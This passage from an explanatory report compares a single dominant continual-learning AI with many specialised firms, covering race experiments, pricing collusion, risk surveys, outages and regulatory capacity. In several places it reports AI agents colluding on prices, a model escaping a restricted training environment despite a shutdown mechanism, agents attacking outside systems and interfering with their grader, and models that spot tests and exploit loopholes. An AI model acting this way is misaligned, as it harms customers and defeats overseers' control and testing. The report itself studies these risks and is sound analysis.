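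Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by their pattern of moves and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two. If many firms relied on the same model to decide how fast to go, the industry could lose much of the variety that separate human managers would bring. Many careful firms might then become careless at once, for example after an update to the model.

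Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers described the company's executive to the model in six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in the seven models that took this test. Among people, attitude to risk made almost no difference. An owner could therefore make the same AI careful or reckless with one sentence, whether the owner controlled a niche or the whole economy.

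Only two small OpenAI models played with more than two companies, and the number of companies had no steady effect.

| Model | Unsafe play with three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe far more often here than in the two-company game, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a third competitor caused this. Pham and colleagues did not run a matching race with two companies, and the points also changed with the number of players. When everyone plays safe, each of N companies earns

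4/N − 1

points a round. That is 1 point with two companies and a third of a point with three, but a loss of 0.2 points with five. Adding companies therefore made safety less profitable as well as increasing the competition. The instructions also became longer, which can affect a language model's behaviour by itself. The experiment doesn't settle whether a market with many developers would be less safe than one with few.

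With three to five companies, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was in the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. However, when the instructions described a risk-loving executive, it played unsafe more often when it was in the lead than when it was last. The likely reason, as with people, is that frequent unsafe play puts a company in the lead.

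It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The researchers also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Which letter stood for "safe" would not have mattered to a careful decision-maker, but retelling the game as a different story changed the model's choices only when P stood for "safe".

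These experiments show how particular models behave under particular instructions. They don't reveal a lasting preference for safety or speed, and an AI that learned from years of real competition might behave quite differently.

### AI agents that set prices

Having many firms limits each firm's power only if they compete. Firms collude when they keep prices high by not undercutting each other. Tomašev and colleagues noted that pricing software can learn to do this without communicating.

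In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple programs set prices in a simulated market and learn by trial and error which prices earned the most. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs learned to charge more than competing firms normally would. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and prices then gradually rose again. With two sellers, profits went about 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. This fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four, so extra competitors helped customers but did not restore full competition. These programs kept learning from their own results, so in one respect they are closer to continual learners than most language models are.

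Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, did not mention collusion and gave the agents no way to communicate. Each agent saw past prices and sales, and kept notes on its plans and what it had learned to use in later rounds. Prices soon settled above the competitive level. Mentioning in the instructions that a lower price usually sells more reduced prices, but not to the competitive level. The agents' plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

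Agents can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) let language models compete in several products at once. Without instructions to collude, the agents came to dominate different products. This is a reason to doubt that specialised learners would keep one another in check. An outsider would have trouble telling whether each firm holds one field because of real differences in skill, as Sutskever expects, or because the systems have learned to avoid competing with each other.

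Pham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yao, Chen and Zhang in which AI agents that played for many rounds sometimes cooperated instead of settling into the competitive outcome that game theory predicts. They also cite a 2025 study by del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes in which language models in simulated markets reproduced broad patterns of human behaviour but used less varied strategies than people did. If sellers think alike, each can more easily guess what the others will do, which should make it easier to collude without communicating.

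When agents can communicate, they may agree on prices. In 2026 the company Andon Labs ran a simulation in which AI agents managed competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been told to do whatever it took to make money, arranged for its competitors to charge the same prices.

Collusion would undo part of the protection that people expect from having many firms. Customers could still switch suppliers, but they would gain little if every supplier charged nearly as much as a monopoly. Collusion could also be harder to correct than open dominance by one firm. Competition law generally punishes agreements between firms, not high prices that each firm arrives at separately, and here there might be no agreement to find. But the firms would still have separate owners and systems, so some protection against coups and shared faults would remain.

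Rival systems that have learned to avoid price wars might also learn not to expose each other's faults, which would weaken mutual checking. The pricing experiments don't test this, because the agents could choose only what to sell and at what price.

Agents that are good at avoiding price wars might also be good at avoiding a reckless race. They keep prices high by watching their rivals, holding back when the rivals do, and punishing any that undercut them. The firms that Fudenberg and Koh study slow down together for similar reasons. A regulator would want the agents to cooperate on safety but compete on price, and none of these experiments shows how to get cooperation on safety without cooperation on price.

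### What experts consider most dangerous

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate 24 dangers. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This reduces the influence of famous or forceful participants and clears up some misunderstandings. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

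Experts rated the severity only of dangers they said they knew about. For each danger, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, affordable ones. The highest level, catastrophe, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

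Two of the 24 dangers roughly match the main worries about the two markets. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" is the danger that those who own or control powerful AI gain too much power and wealth.

| Danger | Experts | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
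|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Without new measures, the experts' estimates of the dangers from competition and from concentrated power are practically equal. The margins of error run from about 12 to 22 percent for competition and from 12 to 25 percent for concentration. With practical measures, the estimated danger falls by more than half for competition and by about two fifths for concentration, so the experts seem to have thought that governments and companies could do more about competition than about concentrated power.

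Their comments suggest why. One thought developers could make the race less intense with a little coordination, for instance by setting up a jointly owned insurance company and using it to police each other. Another thought that only regulation on an unprecedented scale could reverse the concentration already visible in the stock market. A third pointed out that the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to profit from it, which gives them still more power.

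If the experts are right, this is some reason, though not a strong one, to prefer a regulated market with many firms to a dominant learner. Saeri and colleagues described the practical measures in a single sentence, so each expert could imagine a different set. Different people also rated each danger, so some of the gap may come from differences between the raters.

The categories also fit the two markets only loosely. A race can end with one dominant learner, so someone who fears that outcome might rate both dangers as high. Five giant companies could also concentrate power without any one of them being dominant.

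The survey's "multi-agent risks" category comes closer to describing a market of many learners. It includes conflict, collusion and failures that spread from one AI system to another. It was not among the five categories rated most severe, the lowest of which scored 3.44, even though 109 experts said they knew the subject. One expert described it less as a separate danger than as something that makes other dangers worse, and others may have seen it the same way. Another worried more about many human-level AIs coordinating faster than people could intervene than about the first one suddenly taking over.

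The percentages in a survey like this are informed opinions, not measured frequencies. Specialists in a danger tend to give higher estimates than forecasters with a good record, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The threshold of $100 billion is also low compared with a million deaths, so an 18 percent chance of catastrophe doesn't mean an 18 percent chance of mass death. The ratings are more useful for comparing the two dangers, and they give little support to the view that only one is serious.

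## What companies and deployed systems have shown so far

In 2026, a few AI companies lead with general models, many more build and sell products based on those models, and nearly all of them rely on the same few suppliers of chips and computing. This matches neither a single dominant learner nor a world of many specialised ones, but the companies' conduct is still the most direct evidence available on how quickly rivals catch up, whether competitors slow down together and how failures spread.

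### Where the market is concentrated

Concentration is greatest at the bottom of the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips, including ones that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design.

Cloud computing has a few large suppliers. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon took 29 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. AI developers sometimes rent computing from direct rivals. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Elon Musk's data centres, although Musk's company develops competing models.

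Base models come from more companies, and the ranking changes quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026. The top four were closed, meaning customers could use them only through the developer's service. The next four had open weights, which anyone can download and run.

A large share of revenue has not protected companies from faster-growing rivals either. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would overtake a rival with ten times its revenue in two to two and a half years.

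The market for products looks the least concentrated, but many of its sellers build on models from the same developer. For example, the competing companies Cognition and Cursor both sell coding models built on those of the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched its specialised programming model SWE-2 in September 2026. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a base model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-2 Models by Cognition* (2026). Cursor had built its model, Composer 2, on the earlier Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), and added that Cursor used Kimi through a third company's computing platform.

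When Cognition built an earlier model, SWE-1.7, on Kimi K2.7, it found that the base model completed 87 percent of tasks that other models refuse because of human rights concerns. Cognition says it responded by training SWE-1.7 specifically on trustworthiness. So a specialised firm can correct an inherited fault if it knows what to look for. But every other firm that builds on the same base has to make its own correction, and a test for refusals would not find a secret loyalty. Inspecting the training material would help, but Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

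Open weights reduce a base model supplier's power to raise prices or withdraw access. Moonshot can stop publishing new models, but it can't take back copies that other companies have already downloaded.

### How quickly rivals catch up

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models take to match the scores of closed ones. For each open model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

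Other researchers used different tests. The research group Epoch AI compared scores on its own combined index. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks. Eight were private, so developers could not have trained on those questions.

| Measurement | How far open models were behind |
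|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

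The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than they would on new work. Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The true lead is therefore probably longer than three months, but all the estimates are below a year.

The lag has neither grown nor shrunk steadily. Raschka puts it at 71 days when Llama 3.1 405B was released, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla's figures suggest that open models were gaining, because the length of task they could complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But a trend based on few releases can easily change, and there is evidence that at least one leading developer sped up in 2026.

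These lags matter for Patel's scenario, in which a firm puts copies of a learner into every job before anyone else has one. If the copies take six months to become productive, as a new employee might, a rival three months behind would have its own learner before the first firm's copies were productive, while a rival ten months behind would find the jobs already filled. On these estimates, lasting dominance looks difficult but not impossible.

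Rivals can catch up with a leading model today by training on similar public data with methods they have read about or rediscovered. This is weaker evidence about continual learners than about present models, because a rival could not get the experience that a leader's copies had gained inside customers' offices. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies one area where closed developers could pull ahead, possibly by training directly on feedback from their users. It also predicts that businesses will adopt open models for repetitive tasks, and that the income will pay for more models that specialise in one field. The first prediction points towards a dominant learner and the second towards many specialists, but both could come true in different parts of the economy.

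### Whether AI research is widening the lead

If a leading developer's AI speeds up the developer's research, the leader could pull further ahead of rivals who copy it at the old pace. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, looked for such a speed-up at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

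METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

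If a developer doubled its speed, a rival three months behind would lack as much progress as one six months behind at the old speed. This would give Anthropic an advantage only if its rivals had not also sped up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says that AI across the industry has begun to build the next generation of AI. OpenAI has also reported rapid progress in its internal research.

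When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is stronger than the evidence that it is pulling ahead of other developers, because METR offered two other explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

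METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help, less than a year away. Yudkowsky expected this process to carry one project far ahead of the rest. A doubling over a year is much slower than the weeks or hours he considered possible, but faster than Hanson's picture of steady exchange among many projects would suggest.

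Competition limited what outsiders could learn from METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers work faster. A dominant firm would have less reason to hide its methods from competitors, but it would also be under less pressure to give outsiders access.

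METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's own account of the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even a company that competes partly on its reputation for caution could misjudge how close it is to its own limit.

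### Pauses and the call to slow down

OpenAI slowed some of its work twice in 2026, both times after its systems had caused alarm. In the first incident, a group of its agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the account on 18 August.

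Besides the delay, OpenAI had to move many projects into more secure computing environments before they could resume. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much computing as the monitored systems themselves. In the race models, measures like these lower a firm's chance of winning, so OpenAI's decision shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage. But it acted after an embarrassing failure of its own, which is different from holding back when only the public would suffer.

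OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI paused because a research model had reached the internet from a restricted training environment, and a shutdown mechanism failed during the incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company now also requires evidence-based arguments for safety before a model moves from research to wider use.

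For a few weeks, rivals also seemed to be holding back. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* by the technology writer Siegler (2026) compared the industry to a motor race behind a safety car. He noted that the companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement to slow down.

In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk endorsed his call within hours, and Altman promised similar access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that progress should be slower, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top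 A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

Model releases since then show little sign of a slowdown. By Raschka's figures, the best publicly available score was about 337 on 1 September, when Claude Fable 5.1 led, and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 368 by 3 December. In the twelve weeks before September, it had risen by only about 14 points. A model takes months to develop, so an autumn release partly reflects decisions made before the call, and a company could slow its research without delaying a nearly finished product. But METR's work at Anthropic, which continued until the end of October, found acceleration.

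So the companies matched one another's statements much more readily than they matched one another's pace. That fits Gan's model, in which rivals barely slow down when one laboratory does. It fits less well with the hope of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a convincing commitment will make competitors slow down too, though Anthropic's commitment was to admit evaluators, not to slow down.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also spread good practice. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then often become more interested in the same practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the company in the lead. It also depends on rivals competing for the same staff, so the owner of a dominant learner would neither feel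 this pressure nor exert it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to stay ahead makes its competitors race too. If the safety practices that spread are still inadequate, the extra speed may do more harm than the practices prevent. He adds that a company in second place could also set a good example. Amodei agrees but thinks the effect would be weaker. Neither has measured how much speed or safety Anthropic's position has added, so both are relying on judgement.

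Other critics thought slowing down would mainly protect the leading companies. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company in the lead. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports a worry that a freeze could strengthen the largest laboratories just as others are trying to catch up.

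The critics have a point, because Amodei himself presents coordination as a way to gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Whether a limit entrenches the leaders depends on its design. If it stopped only the most capable models from advancing, trailing companies could keep catching up, but if it required every developer to meet the same expensive conditions, small companies would suffer most. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* argues that monitoring costs like OpenAI's will make it harder for new firms to enter. A 20 percent charge on computing scales with a developer's size, but the engineers who build the monitoring system cost about the same for any developer.

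Amodei also says some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict supply, and a joint limit on progress would resemble such an agreement.

### Failures during tests

Other developers' models, like OpenAI's, have reached systems they should not have accessed. During 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic reported four such cases between July and September.

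In the best-documented incidents, at OpenAI and Anthropic, developers gave models difficult cybersecurity tasks in environments that were not isolated enough from the outside world, and the models pursued the tasks beyond the intended limits. In Anthropic's cases, a setup error had connected the models to the internet although their instructions described a simulation, and the models gave too little weight to signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

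OpenAI's monitoring was also incomplete, because the company had concentrated its checks on the work it considered most dangerous and did not apply them to every run in which a model could use tools. It has since extended those checks. OpenAI reports in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that when it had its strongest models test the new barriers, they still found weaknesses.

Amodei describes the agents in the OpenAI case as a devoted collective that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed individual members for the group's success and tried to interfere with the system that graded its work. He considers the incidents elsewhere similar but less severe. Most of the damage was small, but he fears that more capable agents with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

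Failures at four companies don't by themselves prove that their models tend to fail together. If each company had an independent 80 percent chance of such an incident in a year, all four would have one about 41 percent of the time. The incidents could mean only that this kind of failure was likely at all four. Developers with worse monitoring may also have had incidents that they never noticed, so disclosures are a poor measure of how often the failures occur.

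The similar causes are better evidence of a shared weakness. The companies trained their models separately, but all rewarded them for completing hard tasks, tested the same dangerous skill and relied on the same kind of isolated environment. Separate ownership doesn't protect against a mistake that is standard practice in the industry. Such shared practices can cause correlated failures that are different from the shared wrong answers researchers measure on benchmarks, and using more varied base models would not remove this cause.

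Having several companies still had advantages. The failures happened at different times, and a fault in one company's test did not stop its rivals' products from working. Each disclosure could also warn the other companies. Amodei urges every leading developer to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. The owner of a dominant learner would have no other company's accidents to learn from, but might need to correct only one set of testing practices.

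### Outages and single points of failure

A fault at a shared supplier can make rival AI systems unavailable at once, even if their models were built separately. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, cut many people off from both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, along with the social network X and many other services.

Cloudflare traced the failure to a file used by a machine-learning system that distinguishes automated visitors from people. Cloudflare updates this file every few minutes to keep up with changing threats, and sends it to machines throughout its network. A database change doubled the file's size, pushing it over a fixed limit in the software that handles traffic and causing that software to crash. The database at first produced both good and bad files, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed, and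 engineers initially suspected an attack. They restored most traffic after about three hours by going back to an earlier file, and the remaining services after nearly six.

Pooled learning could spread a bad lesson in the same way, but the repair would probably be slower. Cloudflare lost little by restoring the old file, because it was only slightly out of date. The fault also stopped the service, so everyone noticed it, whereas a learner that had picked up bad medical advice would keep working and people might not notice the error.

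A month earlier, a fault in one Amazon cloud region caused even wider disruption. The disruption began on 20 October with an error in the system that directs traffic to a database service, and lasted about fifteen hours. Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted more than 17 million reports from users in over 60 countries. The AI search company Perplexity was among the businesses affected.

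The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 warns of a similar danger from AI models themselves. If organisations in areas such as finance, cybersecurity and defence rely on a few general AI systems, a fault or vulnerability in one of those systems could cause failures across all of them at once. The two outages support the part of this warning about many organisations depending on the same system, but ordinary software caused both, so they don't show how a faulty model would behave.

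Ten specialised learners would protect an economy much better against one model learning something wrong than against an outage at a cloud company that hosted all ten. A hospital that wants a real backup needs a second system with a different base model, cloud supplier and network connection, as well as staff who can work without either system for several hours. Specialised learners would make such a backup possible, but the hospital would have to buy it, and a rarely used second supplier looks like an unnecessary expense while the first is working.

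### How close deployed systems come to either outcome

As of early December 2026, no company is known to sell a system that works in many different jobs, learns from all of them and merges the results into one set of weights.

Some narrow products come closer. In September 2025 Cursor described how it trained Tab, a model that suggests the next change as a programmer types and was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor released a new version to users several times a day, recorded which suggestions they accepted, and trained the next version on the results. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them.

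Tab is a small example of pooled learning, because what it learns from one programmer can reach all the others within hours. It is much easier to correct than a system that practises law or medicine. A programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion within seconds, so Cursor finds out almost immediately whether a new version is worse. A lawyer might not discover for years that a contract was badly drafted. Tab's success is therefore weak evidence of how safely a firm could pool lessons in fields where mistakes take longer to appear.

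The arrangement behind Composer 2 helps show who might benefit from specialised learning. Cursor started with Moonshot's weights and trained them further, so the improvements are in Cursor's version of the model, and Moonshot does not receive them unless Cursor agrees to share them. A supplier of closed models is in a stronger position because its customers' work passes through its computers. Contracts may forbid it to train on that work, though, and customers who want to keep their niches have a strong reason to insist on such terms.

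## How much learning AI regulators and evaluators can check

A regulator approves an AI system based on tests of one version. If the system keeps learning, customers will soon be using a version that nobody outside the firm has tested. The new version may do its job better, but it may also have lost some of its safe behaviour. The regulator can test the system again, limit in advance what may change, or monitor how it behaves in use.

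### How many checks each market needs

If AI works in fifty fields and every system is updated weekly, fifty specialised learners would produce 2,600 new versions a year (50 × 52), each needing a check in one field. A dominant learner would produce only 52 versions, but an update based on its work in tax offices might change how it treats patients. Inspectors would therefore need to check each version in all fifty fields, which also makes 2,600 checks a year.

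| Market | New versions a year | Field checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty specialised learners, updated weekly | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| One dominant learner, updated weekly | 52 | 2,600 |
| Fifty specialised learners, updated monthly | 600 | 600 |
| One dominant learner, updated daily | 365 | 18,250 |
| Five rival general learners, updated weekly | 260 | 13,000 |

Replacing fifty specialists with one firm doesn't change the number of field checks, but updating monthly instead of weekly cuts it by more than three quarters. The number of firms matters mainly when several cover the same fields, as rival general learners would.

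A dominant learner does save work on tests that are the same in every field, such as whether a system refuses to help build a weapon. If g is the work of running these general tests on one version and f is the work of one field check, a year's work is 2,600g + 2,600f for the fifty specialists and 52g + 2,600f for the dominant learner. If g and f are equal, checking the dominant learner takes about half as much work. But field checks will probably take more work than the general tests, because doctors or engineers have to judge the answers. If they take ten times as much, the saving is only 9 percent.

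These counts leave out skills that are dangerous only in combination. Fifty fields make 1,225 pairs, and a dominant learner would be skilled in both fields of every pair. Specialised AIs pose this problem when someone connects them, and an inspector might not know which ones customers had connected.

Pooling what an AI's copies learn in different hospitals can spread a bad lesson to all of them, but it also gives inspectors far fewer versions to examine. If a firm that supplies 1,000 hospitals lets its system learn separately in each, it will produce 52,000 versions a year in medicine alone, compared with 52 if it pools the learning.

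### What evaluators have to work with

Public evaluators are small for a job of this size. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission's AI Office reported more than 125 staff that year, but its work also includes policy and promoting the use of AI. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator.

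If 100 people each spent 45 weeks a year only on field checks, they would have about 1.7 person-weeks for each of the 2,600 checks. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If each check took that long, the same 100 people could complete about 160 a year, or 6 percent of the total.

An evaluator could check versions at random, as tax authorities do with tax returns. If it checks 6 percent of a specialised firm's weekly versions, a firm that neglects safety for one week will probably avoid a check. A firm that neglects safety all year has about a 96 percent chance of being checked at least once. Random checks would discourage lasting neglect but would probably miss a single bad update that did immediate harm.

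Computers can run many tests with little staff time once someone has worked out what to test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework for federal oversight because evaluators have no agreed way to measure several of the dangers it covers. These include loss of control, AI that improves itself, and help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. The framework would leave CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating.

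Existing tests have also become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so evaluators could miss dangerous abilities before release. Continual learning could make this worse, because a system tested for safety every week would have 52 chances a year to learn what tests look like, unless its developer kept the tests out of everything it learned from.

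Shared test tools would save the most work where several firms sell systems for the same field. One good set of medical cases could test them all, and an evaluator would notice if one firm's system did much worse than the rest. Such comparisons would be harder if each field had one clear leader, and harder still with a dominant learner. The evaluator would then have to decide what counts as good performance without a comparable system to look at. AI judges could mark the answers, but they tend to miss mistakes they would make themselves.

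### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can avoid testing every version if they approve a plan for how a system may change. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Under Article 43, a developer must have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer described it in the documents for the first assessment.

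Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased results. For example, if a hiring system rarely recommends older applicants, its customers will hire few of them. The system then has few examples of older people succeeding, and may recommend even fewer.

EU legislators postponed the start of these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

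For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, developers assess their own systems, and authorities can investigate later. The Act doesn't require a public official to examine each system, so thousands of versions are manageable in theory, but the first check depends on the developer's honesty and skill.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines plans for medical devices more closely. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, so the maker can make the planned changes without a new application. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a plan in three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

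Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs, and wants to retrain it as clinics buy new cameras. Its plan might require each version to find at least 95 percent of the cancers in a set of test photographs that were not used to train it. If a version falls short, the company keeps selling the old one. The FDA would judge the plan once instead of every version. In its guidance, the FDA also asks makers to state whether an update will go to every device or adapt each device to local conditions, which is roughly the difference between pooled and separate learning.

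Frequent retesting makes a bad version more likely to pass by luck. Suppose a flawed version has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the firm submits a slightly different version every week without removing the flaw. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes within a year is about 93 percent. Regulators would therefore need stricter pass marks for systems that change often. They would also need a supply of new questions, since a learner might have learned the old ones.

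A plan works best when the maker knows what the system will learn. The skin cancer software can learn about new cameras, but prescribing drugs would go beyond its approved use. A continual learner in a law firm or hospital would be valuable partly because it would learn things nobody had predicted. Its maker could still promise that certain things would not change, for example that the system would never gain permission to spend money or contact strangers. The maker could also promise to stop updating the system if it failed a test of refusals.

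The European and American rules both depend on a system's stated purpose, so they suit specialised learners much better than a dominant one. A firm whose system was meant to do every job could describe almost any change as part of its purpose. Regulators would have to separate the system's uses and approve a plan for each, and one update to the shared model could affect every plan.

### A prescribing system in Utah

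Regulators can also watch what a system does and give it more freedom as it builds a record. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how supervision loosens in stages.

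| Stage | What a physician checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Decisions, after the system has made them |
| Later patients | A weekly sample |

Simple statistics give an idea of how much each stage can reveal. If 3 percent of the system's prescriptions were seriously wrong, the first 100 would have only about a 5 percent chance of all being sound. A clean record over 500 patients gives about 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.6 percent. A weekly sample reveals less. If a new fault affected one prescription in a hundred, a physician who checked, for example, 50 a week would have about a 39 percent chance of seeing it in the first week and an 87 percent chance within four weeks.

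The calculation for 500 patients assumes that the system stays the same. If it learned from every patient, the physician would have approved the early prescriptions of one version and later sampled prescriptions from a different version. The state could move the system back to the first stage after each large update, but with weekly updates it might never leave that stage. The state could instead require the firm to release updates only a few times a year.

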